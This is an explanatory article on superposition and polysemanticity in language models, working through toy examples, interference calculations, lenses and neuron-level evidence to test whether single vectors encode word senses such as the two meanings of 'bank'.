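# Superposition, Polysemanticity and the Reading of Single Vectors as Word Senses in Language Models

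## Words, vectors and neurons in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and computes, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that this entry comes next. The network represents each piece of text as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what such networks compute and how, try to work out what these vectors represent. One common reading is that a vector encodes a sense of a word, for example "bank" as a lender rather than the side of a river. This reading usually relies on two claims about neural networks. Superposition is the claim that a network represents more properties of its input than its vectors have dimensions. Polysemanticity is the claim that single neurons respond to several unrelated things.

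### From token to hidden state

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each one with an integer. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2026) explains that this integer is only an address, so identifier 7193 is no closer in meaning to 7194 than to 20. If "bank" is a single token, as Svozil assumes, it has one row in the embedding matrix, a table with a row of *d* numbers for every vocabulary entry. In the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), the table has 50,257 rows and *d* is 1,600.

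The row for "bank" in the embedding matrix is the word's static embedding, and it holds the same numbers in every text. The vocabulary entry is a word type, and each use of it in a text is an occurrence. "Central bank" and "river bank" contain two occurrences of one type, and both start from the same row. Word order also matters, so the model needs information about position. The simplest method adds a second vector for the place in the text.

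From here on, each occurrence has its own vector. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass this vector through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, a channel that does no processing itself. A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one layer for one occurrence, so a model with 48 layers computes 48 hidden states for every "bank" in a text.

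Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, is the only one that brings in information from other positions. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, someone walks along a pond and notices trees along the bank, and the reader can infer from "pond" which kind of bank it is. Attention lets the model use that word too. Learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To update position *i*, the model scores every available position *j* by taking the dot product of *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ and dividing it by the square root of their dimension. It then turns the scores into weights that sum to one and adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

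In a model that generates text from left to right, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The word "pond" can therefore shape a later "bank", but in "The bank was muddy" the word "muddy" cannot affect the hidden states of "bank" because it comes afterward. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the same point with a sentence that mentions a chicken and a road and breaks off at "it". The vector for "it" may then have aspects of both the chicken and the road.

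A two-dimensional toy example with invented numbers shows the effect. The first coordinate stands for money and the second for water, with "bank" at (1, 1), "pond" at (0, 2) and "loan" at (2, 0). The example leaves out the learned matrices and assumes that attention puts a weight of 0.6 on "bank" itself and 0.4 on the context word. When "bank" follows "pond", its attention output is 0.6 × (1, 1) + 0.4 × (0, 2) = (0.6, 1.4). Adding this to the original (1, 1) gives a hidden state of (1.6, 2.4). When "bank" follows "loan", the same steps give (2.4, 1.6).

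The second part of the layer is the MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"; Jurafsky and Martin call it the feedforward layer). It works on each position separately. In its basic form it multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original size:

MLP(x) = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The middle vector is longer than the input vector. In the original 2017 transformer, the residual stream had 512 dimensions and the middle vector had 2,048. Elhage and colleagues note that this four-to-one ratio is typical.

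### Neurons, directions and similarity

Each of those 2,048 middle values belongs to a neuron. A neuron here is a small formula that multiplies each coordinate of the incoming vector by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive or 0 otherwise. For the "bank" near "pond", a neuron with weights (−0.5, 1) and constant −0.5 computes −0.8 + 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.1. For the "bank" near "loan", it computes −1.2 + 1.6 − 0.5 = −0.1, so it outputs 0. This neuron is sense-selective, at least on these two examples. A neuron with weights (1, 1) and constant −3 outputs 1 in both cases, so it is sense-blind. The neuron's output, or activation, then scales its row of weights in W₂, and the block adds the result to the residual stream.

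Researchers also use directions to look for information that no single neuron or coordinate carries. A direction is a vector considered without regard to its length, and it is usually written as a vector of length 1. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The inner product of a hidden state with a direction measures how far the hidden state extends along that direction. In the toy case, the direction (0, 1) stands for water. Its inner product with the hidden state of "bank" near "pond" is 1.6 × 0 + 2.4 × 1 = 2.4, and its inner product with that of "bank" near "loan" is 1.6.

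Inner products grow with the length of the vectors. Cosine similarity removes this effect by dividing the inner product by both lengths. It runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for identical ones. The two hidden states of "bank" have an inner product of 7.68 and a length of about 2.88 each, so their cosine similarity is 7.68 / 8.32, or about 0.92. This is high for two unrelated meanings because both states contain the same vector, 1.6 × (1, 1), and differ only in their perpendicular remainders, (0, 0.8) and (0.8, 0).

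Real coordinates have no labels like "money" and "water". Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, and the model would behave exactly as before. The stream's structure therefore gives no reason to look for meaning in its individual coordinates. Neurons differ because ReLU acts on each of them separately, so a rotation would change the result.

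A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and researchers usually take it to correspond to a direction. Svozil describes reading such a direction by fitting a unit vector *u* to examples at a chosen layer, fixing a baseline *h*₀ that counts as zero, and computing the inner product of *u* with *h* − *h*₀ for any hidden state *h*. The result depends on the layer, the data and the fitting method. A space of *d* dimensions has room for at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition would let a model use more than *d* directions by making them only nearly perpendicular.

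### Word senses and polysemantic neurons

In another chapter of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a word sense as "a discrete representation of one aspect of the meaning of a word". Dictionaries divide meaning into discrete senses, though meaning itself may not divide this way. They list "bank" as an institution that takes deposits and makes loans, and as sloping land, especially beside water. Another sense is the building that houses the institution, as in "the bank is on the corner".

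The building and institution senses of "bank" are related, and the same pair of senses recurs with "school", "university" and "hospital". This is polysemy, in which one word form has several related senses. The lender and riverside senses are an example of homonymy, in which one form has unrelated senses (the two words share a distant Germanic ancestor, but few speakers would guess this). Jurafsky and Martin mention the narrow definition of polysemy, which requires related senses, but use the term for any ambiguity between senses, as does Svozil. The narrow definition is useful because it separates two cases that a model might well treat differently.

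A sense also differs from a semantic feature, which is a reusable property that helps to characterize many senses without being the full meaning of any of them. Svozil's example is animacy. Being next to water is another such property, and it applies to "shore" and "quay" as much as to one sense of "bank". A direction that tracks this property would separate many river banks from lenders, but it would not be a direction for a sense of "bank".

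Polysemanticity sounds like polysemy but is a property of neurons and other units inside a network. A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things and monosemantic if it responds to only one. A neuron that is active for legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script would be polysemantic even if no ambiguous word were involved. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 finding by Geva and colleagues that the neurons they examined in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

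Polysemanticity and polysemy are easiest to confuse when a single neuron is active for "bank" in both of its main senses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) examines this case. Standard measures count such a neuron as compressing two unrelated concepts. But the neuron may be responding to the word form "bank", in which case the ambiguity is in English rather than in the neuron.

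### Lenses

A hidden state is hard to interpret as a list of numbers, but it can be translated into words. The model already does this at the last layer, where it multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, W_U. This gives every vocabulary entry a score, the inner product of the vector with that entry's row in the matrix. Higher scores mean higher probabilities for the next token. Training pushes the final vector towards this prediction, so the residual stream in the highest layers usually represents the following token, as Jurafsky and Martin observe. The last hidden state at "bank" may therefore represent the next word more than "bank" itself.

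A lens applies the same kind of translation to an earlier layer. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, multiplies an intermediate hidden state by the unembedding matrix. If the row for "river" were (0, 1) and the row for "money" were (1, 0), the hidden state for "bank" near "pond" would score 2.4 for "river" and 1.6 for "money". This method treats the remaining layers as if they changed nothing, which *U-Space* (2026) calls treating them as the identity. It works fairly well near the end of the network and worse in earlier layers, where the model may store the same information along other directions.

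In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a correction for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its Jacobian lens first estimates what the remaining layers do, on average, to a vector at a given layer. Imagine nudging the hidden state at layer ℓ slightly and recording how the final-layer vectors move, at the same position and at all later ones. For small nudges the relation is approximately linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The researchers averaged these matrices over positions and over a thousand prompts, because a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to express a concept with the use it makes of that concept in one context. The result is one matrix J_ℓ per layer, and the lens computes

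scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. Setting J_ℓ to the identity gives back the logit lens. Each vocabulary token gets one direction per layer, and, apart from the rescaling, its score is the inner product of the hidden state with that direction.

On Anthropic's Claude models, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers. The Jacobian lens gives readable output at earlier layers than the logit lens does, though its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. This advantage may not hold for every model. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

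Lens directions also allow interventions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the lens partway through the computation, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such experiments test whether the model uses a representation, not just whether an observer can read it. A lens is limited in how it can separate word senses, though, because it has only one direction for the token "bank" at each layer. Any difference between the lender and the riverside has to show up in the scores of other words.

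### The argument from vectors to senses

Papers seldom spell out the argument from these facts about networks to the claim that a vector encodes a word sense, so the version below is a reconstruction. Its first three premises follow the superposition hypothesis as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* states it, in which activations are sparse sums of feature directions and there are more feature directions than dimensions.

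1. Features are directions. Each property that the model represents corresponds to a direction in the space of its activations, and a hidden state is approximately a sum of such directions, each multiplied by a strength.
2. There are more features than dimensions, so neurons mix them. The directions cannot all be perpendicular, and one neuron takes part in representing several features.
3. Few features are active at once. Out of a very large stock, any one occurrence of "bank" involves only a small number.
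4. Some readout can therefore isolate one feature. With so few others active, little gets in the way. The readout might be an inner product with a suitable direction, a lens, or a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.
5. What the readout isolates is a word sense that the model uses. It picks out "bank" as a lender, say, and not the spelling or the general topic of money, and the model's later computation depends on it.

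The conclusion is that the vector in question encodes that sense. Premises 1 to 4 are about features of any kind, including a word's part of speech or the length of a line of text. Word senses first appear in premise 5. "The vector in question" can mean the static embedding of "bank", the hidden state of one occurrence of the word, or a direction from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

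## The superposition hypothesis

The first three premises of that argument make up the superposition hypothesis: features are directions, a network has more features than dimensions, and only a few features are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the hypothesis its standard form and showed that superposition occurs in very small networks. The evidence for superposition in large language models is less direct.

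### Features that add

Researchers call the premise that features are directions the linear representation hypothesis. In its usual form, an activation vector h is a weighted sum:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₙaₙ

The vector aᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the number zᵢ is its strength, which is zero when the feature is absent. If one feature is "this text is about finance" and another is "this word is a noun", the hidden state of the noun "bank" in a text about finance contains the sum of the two vectors, weighted by their strengths. Elhage and colleagues point out that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the text. Computing whether a passage is about finance may take many layers, and only the last step, from strengths to vector, is linear.

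Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the equation combines two claims. The first is that features add and scale, so two features together give the sum of their vectors, and a stronger feature gives a longer vector. The second is that every feature is one-dimensional, meaning that it corresponds to a single direction. Olah considers the first claim much deeper, because most interpretability methods would need little change if some features had several dimensions.

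Suppose a model places the days of the week on a circle in a plane, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. The day is then a single two-dimensional feature, and its vector can still add to the vectors of other features. A researcher could find a direction for "Tuesday", but it would be one of infinitely many around the circle, and nothing would distinguish it as a separate unit. The same might be true of a word whose meanings have no sharp boundaries between them.

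In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish writing features into a vector from reading them back. They call the first linear representation, which is the equation above, and the second linear accessibility. A feature is linearly accessible if the inner product of h with some probe vector bᵢ gives the feature's strength to within a small error. The probe vector can differ from the representation vector aᵢ. For example, in two dimensions, let "cat" have the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" the vector (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.6, so they are far from perpendicular. The probe (1, −0.75) still reads "cat" exactly, because its inner product is 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (0.6, 0.8).

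Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's two vectors can be almost perpendicular, although this requires long vectors and does not happen if all lengths are close to 1. A direction that reads "lender" accurately may therefore differ from the direction the model adds when it represents a lender.

### More directions than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues express superposition with a matrix W whose columns are the n feature directions. The n × n matrix WᵀW contains the inner products between all pairs of directions. Superposition means that WᵀW has no inverse, which is always true when n is greater than d. Linear algebra alone then cannot recover every combination of strengths from h. Nobody disputes that a network could satisfy this definition. The superposition hypothesis is the empirical claim that trained networks do, and that many neurons are polysemantic as a result.

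A space of d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a weighted sum of n nonzero, mutually perpendicular vectors is zero, taking the inner product of that sum with any one of the vectors removes every other term, so that vector's weight must be zero. The same is true of every vector in the sum, so the vectors are linearly independent, and a space of d dimensions can contain at most d linearly independent vectors.

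Far more directions fit if they need only be nearly perpendicular. Define the overlap of two directions as the absolute value of their cosine similarity, and ask how many directions can have pairwise overlaps below some limit ε. Garg and colleagues give a standard proof that uses random vectors:

1. Build each vector from d coordinates that are +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability. Every such vector has length 1.
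2. The inner product of two of these vectors is the average of d independent coin flips worth +1 or −1. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such an average strays from zero, the overlap exceeds ε with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/2).
3. Among n vectors there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The union bound is the rule that the chance of at least one bad pair is no more than the sum of the chances for each pair, here n(n − 1) exp(−dε²/2).
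4. This sum is below 1 if n is no larger than exp(dε²/4). The random procedure then has some chance of producing no bad pair at all, so at least one set of n directions with every overlap within the limit must exist.

The residual stream has 768 dimensions in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest. The formula guarantees the following numbers of directions:

| Largest overlap allowed | d = 768 | d = 1,600 |
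|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 55 |
| 0.2 | about 2,200 | about 8.9 million |
| 0.3 | about 32 million | about 4 quadrillion |

The top row shows that these figures are lower bounds, since 768 dimensions have room for 768 perpendicular directions. The proof is too weak to give a useful figure at that tolerance. The growth in the lower rows is real, and it explains why slightly relaxing the requirement that directions be perpendicular matters so much in a large space. Svozil cautions that these are counts of available directions, which training may not use.

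### Interference

The price of overlap is interference. Let a hidden state contain a feature with direction u and strength a, and another with direction v and strength b, where u and v have length 1:

h = au + bv

The inner product with u is

u·h = a + b(u·v)

The second term is an error. With an overlap of 0.2, the readout is 0.2 instead of 0 when the u feature is absent and the v feature has strength 1. The error disappears when the directions are perpendicular.

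Each additional active feature adds another such term. For random directions, each inner product is zero on average and has a mean square of 1/d. (The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average.) Since the terms have random signs, their mean squares add. If k features are active, all with strength 1, the typical error in reading one of them is √((k − 1)/d), or roughly √(k/d). For 20 active features in 768 dimensions, this is about 0.16, compared with a signal of 1.

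The estimate can be wrong because training does not choose directions at random, and related features may have large overlaps with the same sign. In the worst case, the errors add directly. With overlaps of 0.2, 19 other features of strength 1 can produce an error of 3.8, which is much larger than the signal. Stronger features also add more error, and a single feature of strength 10 typically contributes 0.36 by itself. The error can be smaller than the estimate if features that often occur together have well-separated directions.

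A typical error of 0.16 is also a bigger problem when checking a whole dictionary of features than when checking one. Suppose that 32 million features share the 768 dimensions, that 20 are active, and that the errors follow a normal distribution. About one absent feature in a thousand will then read above 0.5. Someone who tests a hidden state for "lender" alone will therefore rarely be misled, but someone who lists every feature that reads above 0.5 will get about 31,000 false alarms along with the 20 real features.

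Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions would rule out such errors. Keeping every overlap below the permitted error divided by k is enough. For an error of 0.5 and 20 active features, the limit is 0.025, and by the formula above, 32 million directions with overlaps below that limit fit into about 110,000 dimensions. They also prove that the required dimension grows almost with the square of k for any linear readout, so a better linear probe cannot reduce it much. Adding a constant and an activation function to the probe makes little difference. A nonlinear method that searches for the sparsest combination of features consistent with h needs only on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions, which is about 290 here, multiplied by a constant that the theory does not determine.

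These guarantees cover every combination of 20 features, including combinations that never occur in text, so a real model could work with weaker ones. They still matter for premise 4 of the argument from vectors to senses, because a search may recover information from the vector even when an inner product gives the wrong answer.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues wanted to see whether training would produce superposition without anyone building it in. Since nobody knows the true features of a real text, they made artificial ones. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this list into fewer dimensions and tries to restore it:

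h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. The network reads each feature with the same direction that it used to write it, adds a constant from b, and applies ReLU. Training minimizes the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

When a network has two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, how it represents them depends on their sparsity. If all the features are always active, the network represents the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and discards the rest. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features as two pairs of opposite directions and drops the least important feature. At 90%, it represents all five in directions that form a pentagon. The same sequence, from perpendicular directions to pairs to more crowded arrangements, appeared with 80 features in 20 dimensions.

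None of this happens without the ReLU. However sparse the features are, a linear version of the network stores only as many as it has dimensions, starting with the most important. A case with two equally important features and one dimension shows why. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other, and the network has no constant b. If the network stores only one feature, the error is 1 whenever the other is active, which is p on average. If it instead stores both as an antipodal pair, with directions 1 and −1, then h = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. When only x₁ is active, the outputs are 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The average error is 2p, and shortening the vectors never brings it below p. Making the features rarer does not help the pair, because it lowers the error of both options.

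ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the pair now gives the correct answer unless both features are active. In that case they cancel, both outputs are 0 and the squared error is 2. This happens with probability p², so the average error is 2p². Storing a single feature gives an average error of p, which is larger than 2p² whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, the average error is 0.02 for the pair and 0.1 for a single feature. In this network, then, superposition gives a lower error than storing a single feature only with a nonlinearity and sparse features. It remains geometrically possible without a nonlinearity, as the linear probes of Garg and colleagues show.

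The pentagon makes a further point about coordinates. If feature 1 lies along the horizontal axis and the directions have length 1, they are:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Second coordinate | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

The first coordinate of h mixes all five features and the second mixes four. A value of 0.31 in the first coordinate could come from a weak feature 1, or from feature 2 or 5 at full strength. Rotating the axes does not separate the features, because a coordinate can omit two features only if their directions are identical or opposite, and no two directions in a pentagon are. Every coordinate therefore mixes at least four features, even though each feature has a definite direction.

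Reading along those directions works as long as the features are sparse. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the five inner products are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU removes the negative values, and a negative constant in b can remove the two false readings of 0.31. The trained networks have slightly negative constants, and slightly longer vectors to make up for the lost signal. But if features 1 and 3 are both active, their vectors add up to (0.19, 0.59), which points in exactly the direction of feature 2. The inner product is then 0.62 for feature 2, which is inactive, and only 0.19 for each of the two active features.

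The directions a network learns also depend on which features occur together. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that always appear together, the network gave them perpendicular directions if it had enough dimensions, whereas features that never appear together got opposite directions. The lender and riverside senses of "bank" almost never appear together, since an occurrence of the word has at most one of them, except in puns. If language models behaved like the toy network, a strong reading for one sense could just be a negative reading for the other. A single direction would then separate the two senses, and it would be wrong to count them as two features with two directions.

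*Toy Models of Superposition* says it is very unclear how much of its findings would carry over to real networks. The neat polygons in particular may occur only in the toy model. Later work at a larger scale found the same trade-off but no polygons. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of network on 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. All the features were equally important and equally frequent, so there was no obvious reason to drop any particular one. Narrow networks nevertheless stored some features with substantial vectors and gave the rest vectors close to zero. There were always more stored features than dimensions, and their number grew with the network's width until every feature was stored.

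The width at which this happens is proportional to E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. For these values, the width is about 265 times a constant. This has the same form as the compressed-sensing limit for nonlinear readouts. It is much lower than the width required for guaranteed linear readouts, because the network minimizes average error, which allows rare failures. In a version with unequal frequencies, the common features got their vectors first. By the same logic, a small model might have no direction for a rare sense of a word, even if it has one for a common sense of that word.

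### Storage and computation

The toy network only stores and retrieves its features. Its hidden vector resembles a transformer's residual stream in that both can be rotated without changing any output. In the toy network, this means rotating the pentagon. The way features mix in each coordinate therefore has no effect on behavior, and it would be a mistake to treat the polysemanticity of residual stream coordinates as a discovery about the model.

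The neurons in an MLP block, where a rotation would change the result, also have to compute new features from old ones, such as "the word is *bank* and the text is about rivers". Elhage and colleagues tested this with the absolute value function, which needs two neurons for each input, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three inputs and six neurons, each input could have its own pair. When the inputs were sparse, networks could compute the function for more inputs than they had pairs of neurons. Elhage and colleagues call this computation in superposition and suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones.

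Another variant had ten features, five neurons and a ReLU in the hidden layer. Each neuron represented one feature when features were active at least half the time, but all five represented several when features were active 8% of the time or less. This experiment has a serious weakness, which the paper acknowledges. The task was again only to copy the input, so the hidden ReLU served no useful purpose.

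Superposition in the neurons does not imply superposition in the residual stream, or vice versa. A feature that several neurons compute together can become a single direction in the residual stream. A search for a sense of "bank" might therefore fail on individual neurons but succeed on the hidden state.

### Evidence from language models

The best-known early evidence from real models concerns computation in neurons and comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a property of the text from the activations of at most k neurons. A single neuron carries the property if the classifier is accurate with k = 1. If it needs several neurons to be accurate, the property may be spread across them.

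Twenty-one of their properties were compound words, such as "social security", whose parts mean something different on their own. The researchers looked for neurons that were active for the whole compound and inactive when either word appeared in other combinations. They found many that passed this test almost perfectly. But on a much larger sample of text, the same neurons were active for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "factors" in "prime factors" and also to a fragment that began "International Coven". No single neuron identified "social security" reliably, but the summed activations of three neurons in one layer separated it almost completely from everything else, because the three did not respond to the same unrelated phrases.

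This fits the toy model well. Only one pair of words can end at any given position, so detectors for word pairs are about as sparse as features can be. Neurons in the first quarter of the layers also had large incoming weights and strongly negative constants, as expected if they were suppressing interference. In the middle layers, by contrast, some neurons seemed to detect a single feature, such as French text. When the researchers fixed one French neuron at zero in the smallest model, its prediction loss on French text rose by 8%. In the largest model, the increase was 0.2%.

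Gurnee and colleagues point out that a property that needs three neurons may be in superposition or may be a combination of three other properties. "Living female soccer player", for example, could be the joint activity of three monosemantic neurons, one for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. Superposition is the more natural explanation for "social security", because the neurons involved also respond to many unrelated things.

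The experiment provides less evidence about word senses, because the probes learned to recognize a sequence of two tokens. A neuron that detects this sequence would give the same results as one that detects the government program. Telling the two apart would require texts that mention the program in other words or use the phrase with another meaning.

Evidence on the number of features is harder to get. By 2024 Anthropic had trained a sparse autoencoder with 13 million features on its model Claude. Olah noted that some of these features were for neighborhoods of San Francisco, but that the model also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah concluded that there must be at least a hundred times as many features, since each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places. This assumes that everything the model has information about has its own direction.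 A model could instead represent a coffee shop by combining features for its neighborhood, type of business and parts of its name, and would then need far fewer features.

Researchers can measure the geometry directly only for vectors they can list. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured the overlap between rows of the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary entry, in four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/d as model width d increased, as it does in the toy network when all features are present. Liu, Liu and Gore conclude that language models are in strong superposition and use this to explain why wider models have lower loss.

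This is weaker evidence about word senses than it looks. The vocabulary is many times larger than d by design, so the output vectors have to overlap. Random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of 1/d, and a vocabulary of this size can't go much lower. For GPT-2's 50,257 entries in 768 dimensions, the Welch bound, which is the lowest possible mean squared overlap, is 98% of the random value. The measurement shows that the output vectors are well spread, but its features are tokens, so "bank" counts as one feature however many senses it has.

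A more basic question is whether a model has a definite set of features at all. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) test this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that the linear representation hypothesis holds and that features are sparse and occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that the dictionary of directions is then essentially unique. No other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer active features, and any smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many active features for some texts.

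In practice sparse autoencoders seem to contradict this, because different training runs find different features and larger dictionaries split broad features into narrow ones. The researchers propose that a dictionary that is too small picks up the most common true features first, so features found by a small autoencoder should still be there in larger ones. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a vector for uses such as search. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger sizes. When the researchers changed the training texts instead of the dictionary size, 26% to 59% of features matched between pairs of dictionaries, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds perpendicular directions.

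These figures are much better than the reputation of sparse autoencoders suggests. The theory predicts such results, but a consistent bias in the training method towards certain common patterns could also produce them. The embedding models also produce one vector for a whole text, so a stable feature could represent the topic of banking without showing how a language model represents any particular use of the word "bank".

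## Why single neurons respond to several things

Researchers observe polysemanticity when they collect the passages on which a neuron is most active and cannot see what the passages have in common. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition is only one explanation of that observation. Premise 2 of the argument from vectors to senses combines the observation with this explanation by claiming that neurons mix features because the features outnumber the dimensions.

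For several years, few interpretability researchers questioned the view that individual neurons are hard to understand. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that although neurons are the obvious units of computation, they are the wrong units for understanding a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still gives polysemanticity as a reason to look beyond individual neurons. During 2026, however, several groups reported that neurons in current models are much easier to understand than this view suggests.

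### Explanations other than superposition

A network can mix features in its neurons even when it has room to keep them apart. Suppose a block of neurons has to multiply two numbers, x and y. Neurons cannot multiply directly, but they can approximate squares with a few straight pieces, and

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

The product xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. If a network computes the product this way, one group of neurons depends on x + y and another on x − y. A researcher who varies x and y separately will find that a neuron in the first group becomes active when either is large, and may call it polysemantic. But there are only two features, they are perpendicular, and rotating the axes recovers them. One could also say that x + y and x − y are the real features and that the researcher started from the wrong list. ReLU gives training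 a reason to align features with neurons, because mixing features causes errors when two are active together. If the features are sparse, this seldom happens, so the pressure to separate them is weak.

Chance is another possible cause. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that small networks can become polysemantic even when they have more than enough neurons to give each feature its own. The random starting weights sometimes tie two unrelated features to the same neuron, and training strengthens both ties instead of moving one feature elsewhere. As a rough illustration, if 1,000 features each settle at random on one of 10,000 neurons, each of the 499,500 pairs of features has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a neuron. About 50 pairs would share one, while some 9,000 neurons would have no feature.

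*Signal in the Noise* (Gong et al., 2026) found counterintuitive interference patterns that two small models had in common. Interventions derived from these patterns also changed the behavior of much larger models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Something other than the starting weights must produce the patterns, because chance alone would lead networks with different starting weights to mix different features. The cause could be superposition, but it could also be any regularity in the text that the models learned from.

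A third possibility is that the same direction means different things at different strengths. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector, a vector added to a model's hidden states to change its behavior. It steered the model toward a different task at each of four lengths. Hewitt also trained pairs of vectors that each worked for one task but steered toward an unrelated task when added together. If a neuron's meaning also changed with its strength, a reader who pooled its weak and strong activations would see several unrelated topics. However, Hewitt had to search for these vectors, and they act on hidden states, not neurons. The experiment shows that a model can process a direction in this way, but not how often ordinary training leads models to do so.

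Finally, a neuron may come to respond to several things because the concept it detects expands to related ones. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The finished neuron is active for both a fragment of spelling and a phrase about home repairs, a combination that would probably seem arbitrary to someone who had not seen how each step led to the next.

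Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about which features share a neuron. On the superposition account, a network short of neurons should combine features that rarely occur together, because they seldom interfere. On Cammarata's account, it combines similar features, so one neuron covers many kinds of car until the network is big enough to give some of them their own. The difference is less clear for real text, where features are correlated. If two features usually occur together, an overlap between them is often harmless or even useful, since the presence of one is evidence for the other. Finding related features in one neuron therefore does not disprove superposition, though unrelated features are harder to explain on Cammarata's account.

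### Circuits made of neurons

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether neurons are a worse basis for explaining a model's behavior than the features of sparse autoencoders. Their main task was subject-verb agreement. Given "The athlete that the managers like", Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has to assign a higher probability to "does" than to "do". A circuit for this task is a small set of units that accounts for most of the model's behavior on it.

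To find a circuit, the researchers estimated how much each unit contributes to the difference between the scores of the two verb forms. They kept the highest-ranked units, fixed all the others at their average activations, and measured how much of the original difference remained, which they call faithfulness. A perfect circuit would preserve all of it. They also fixed the circuit's units and left the rest of the model alone, which should remove the difference entirely if the circuit is perfect. With 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs for each of four sentence patterns, about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no sparser.

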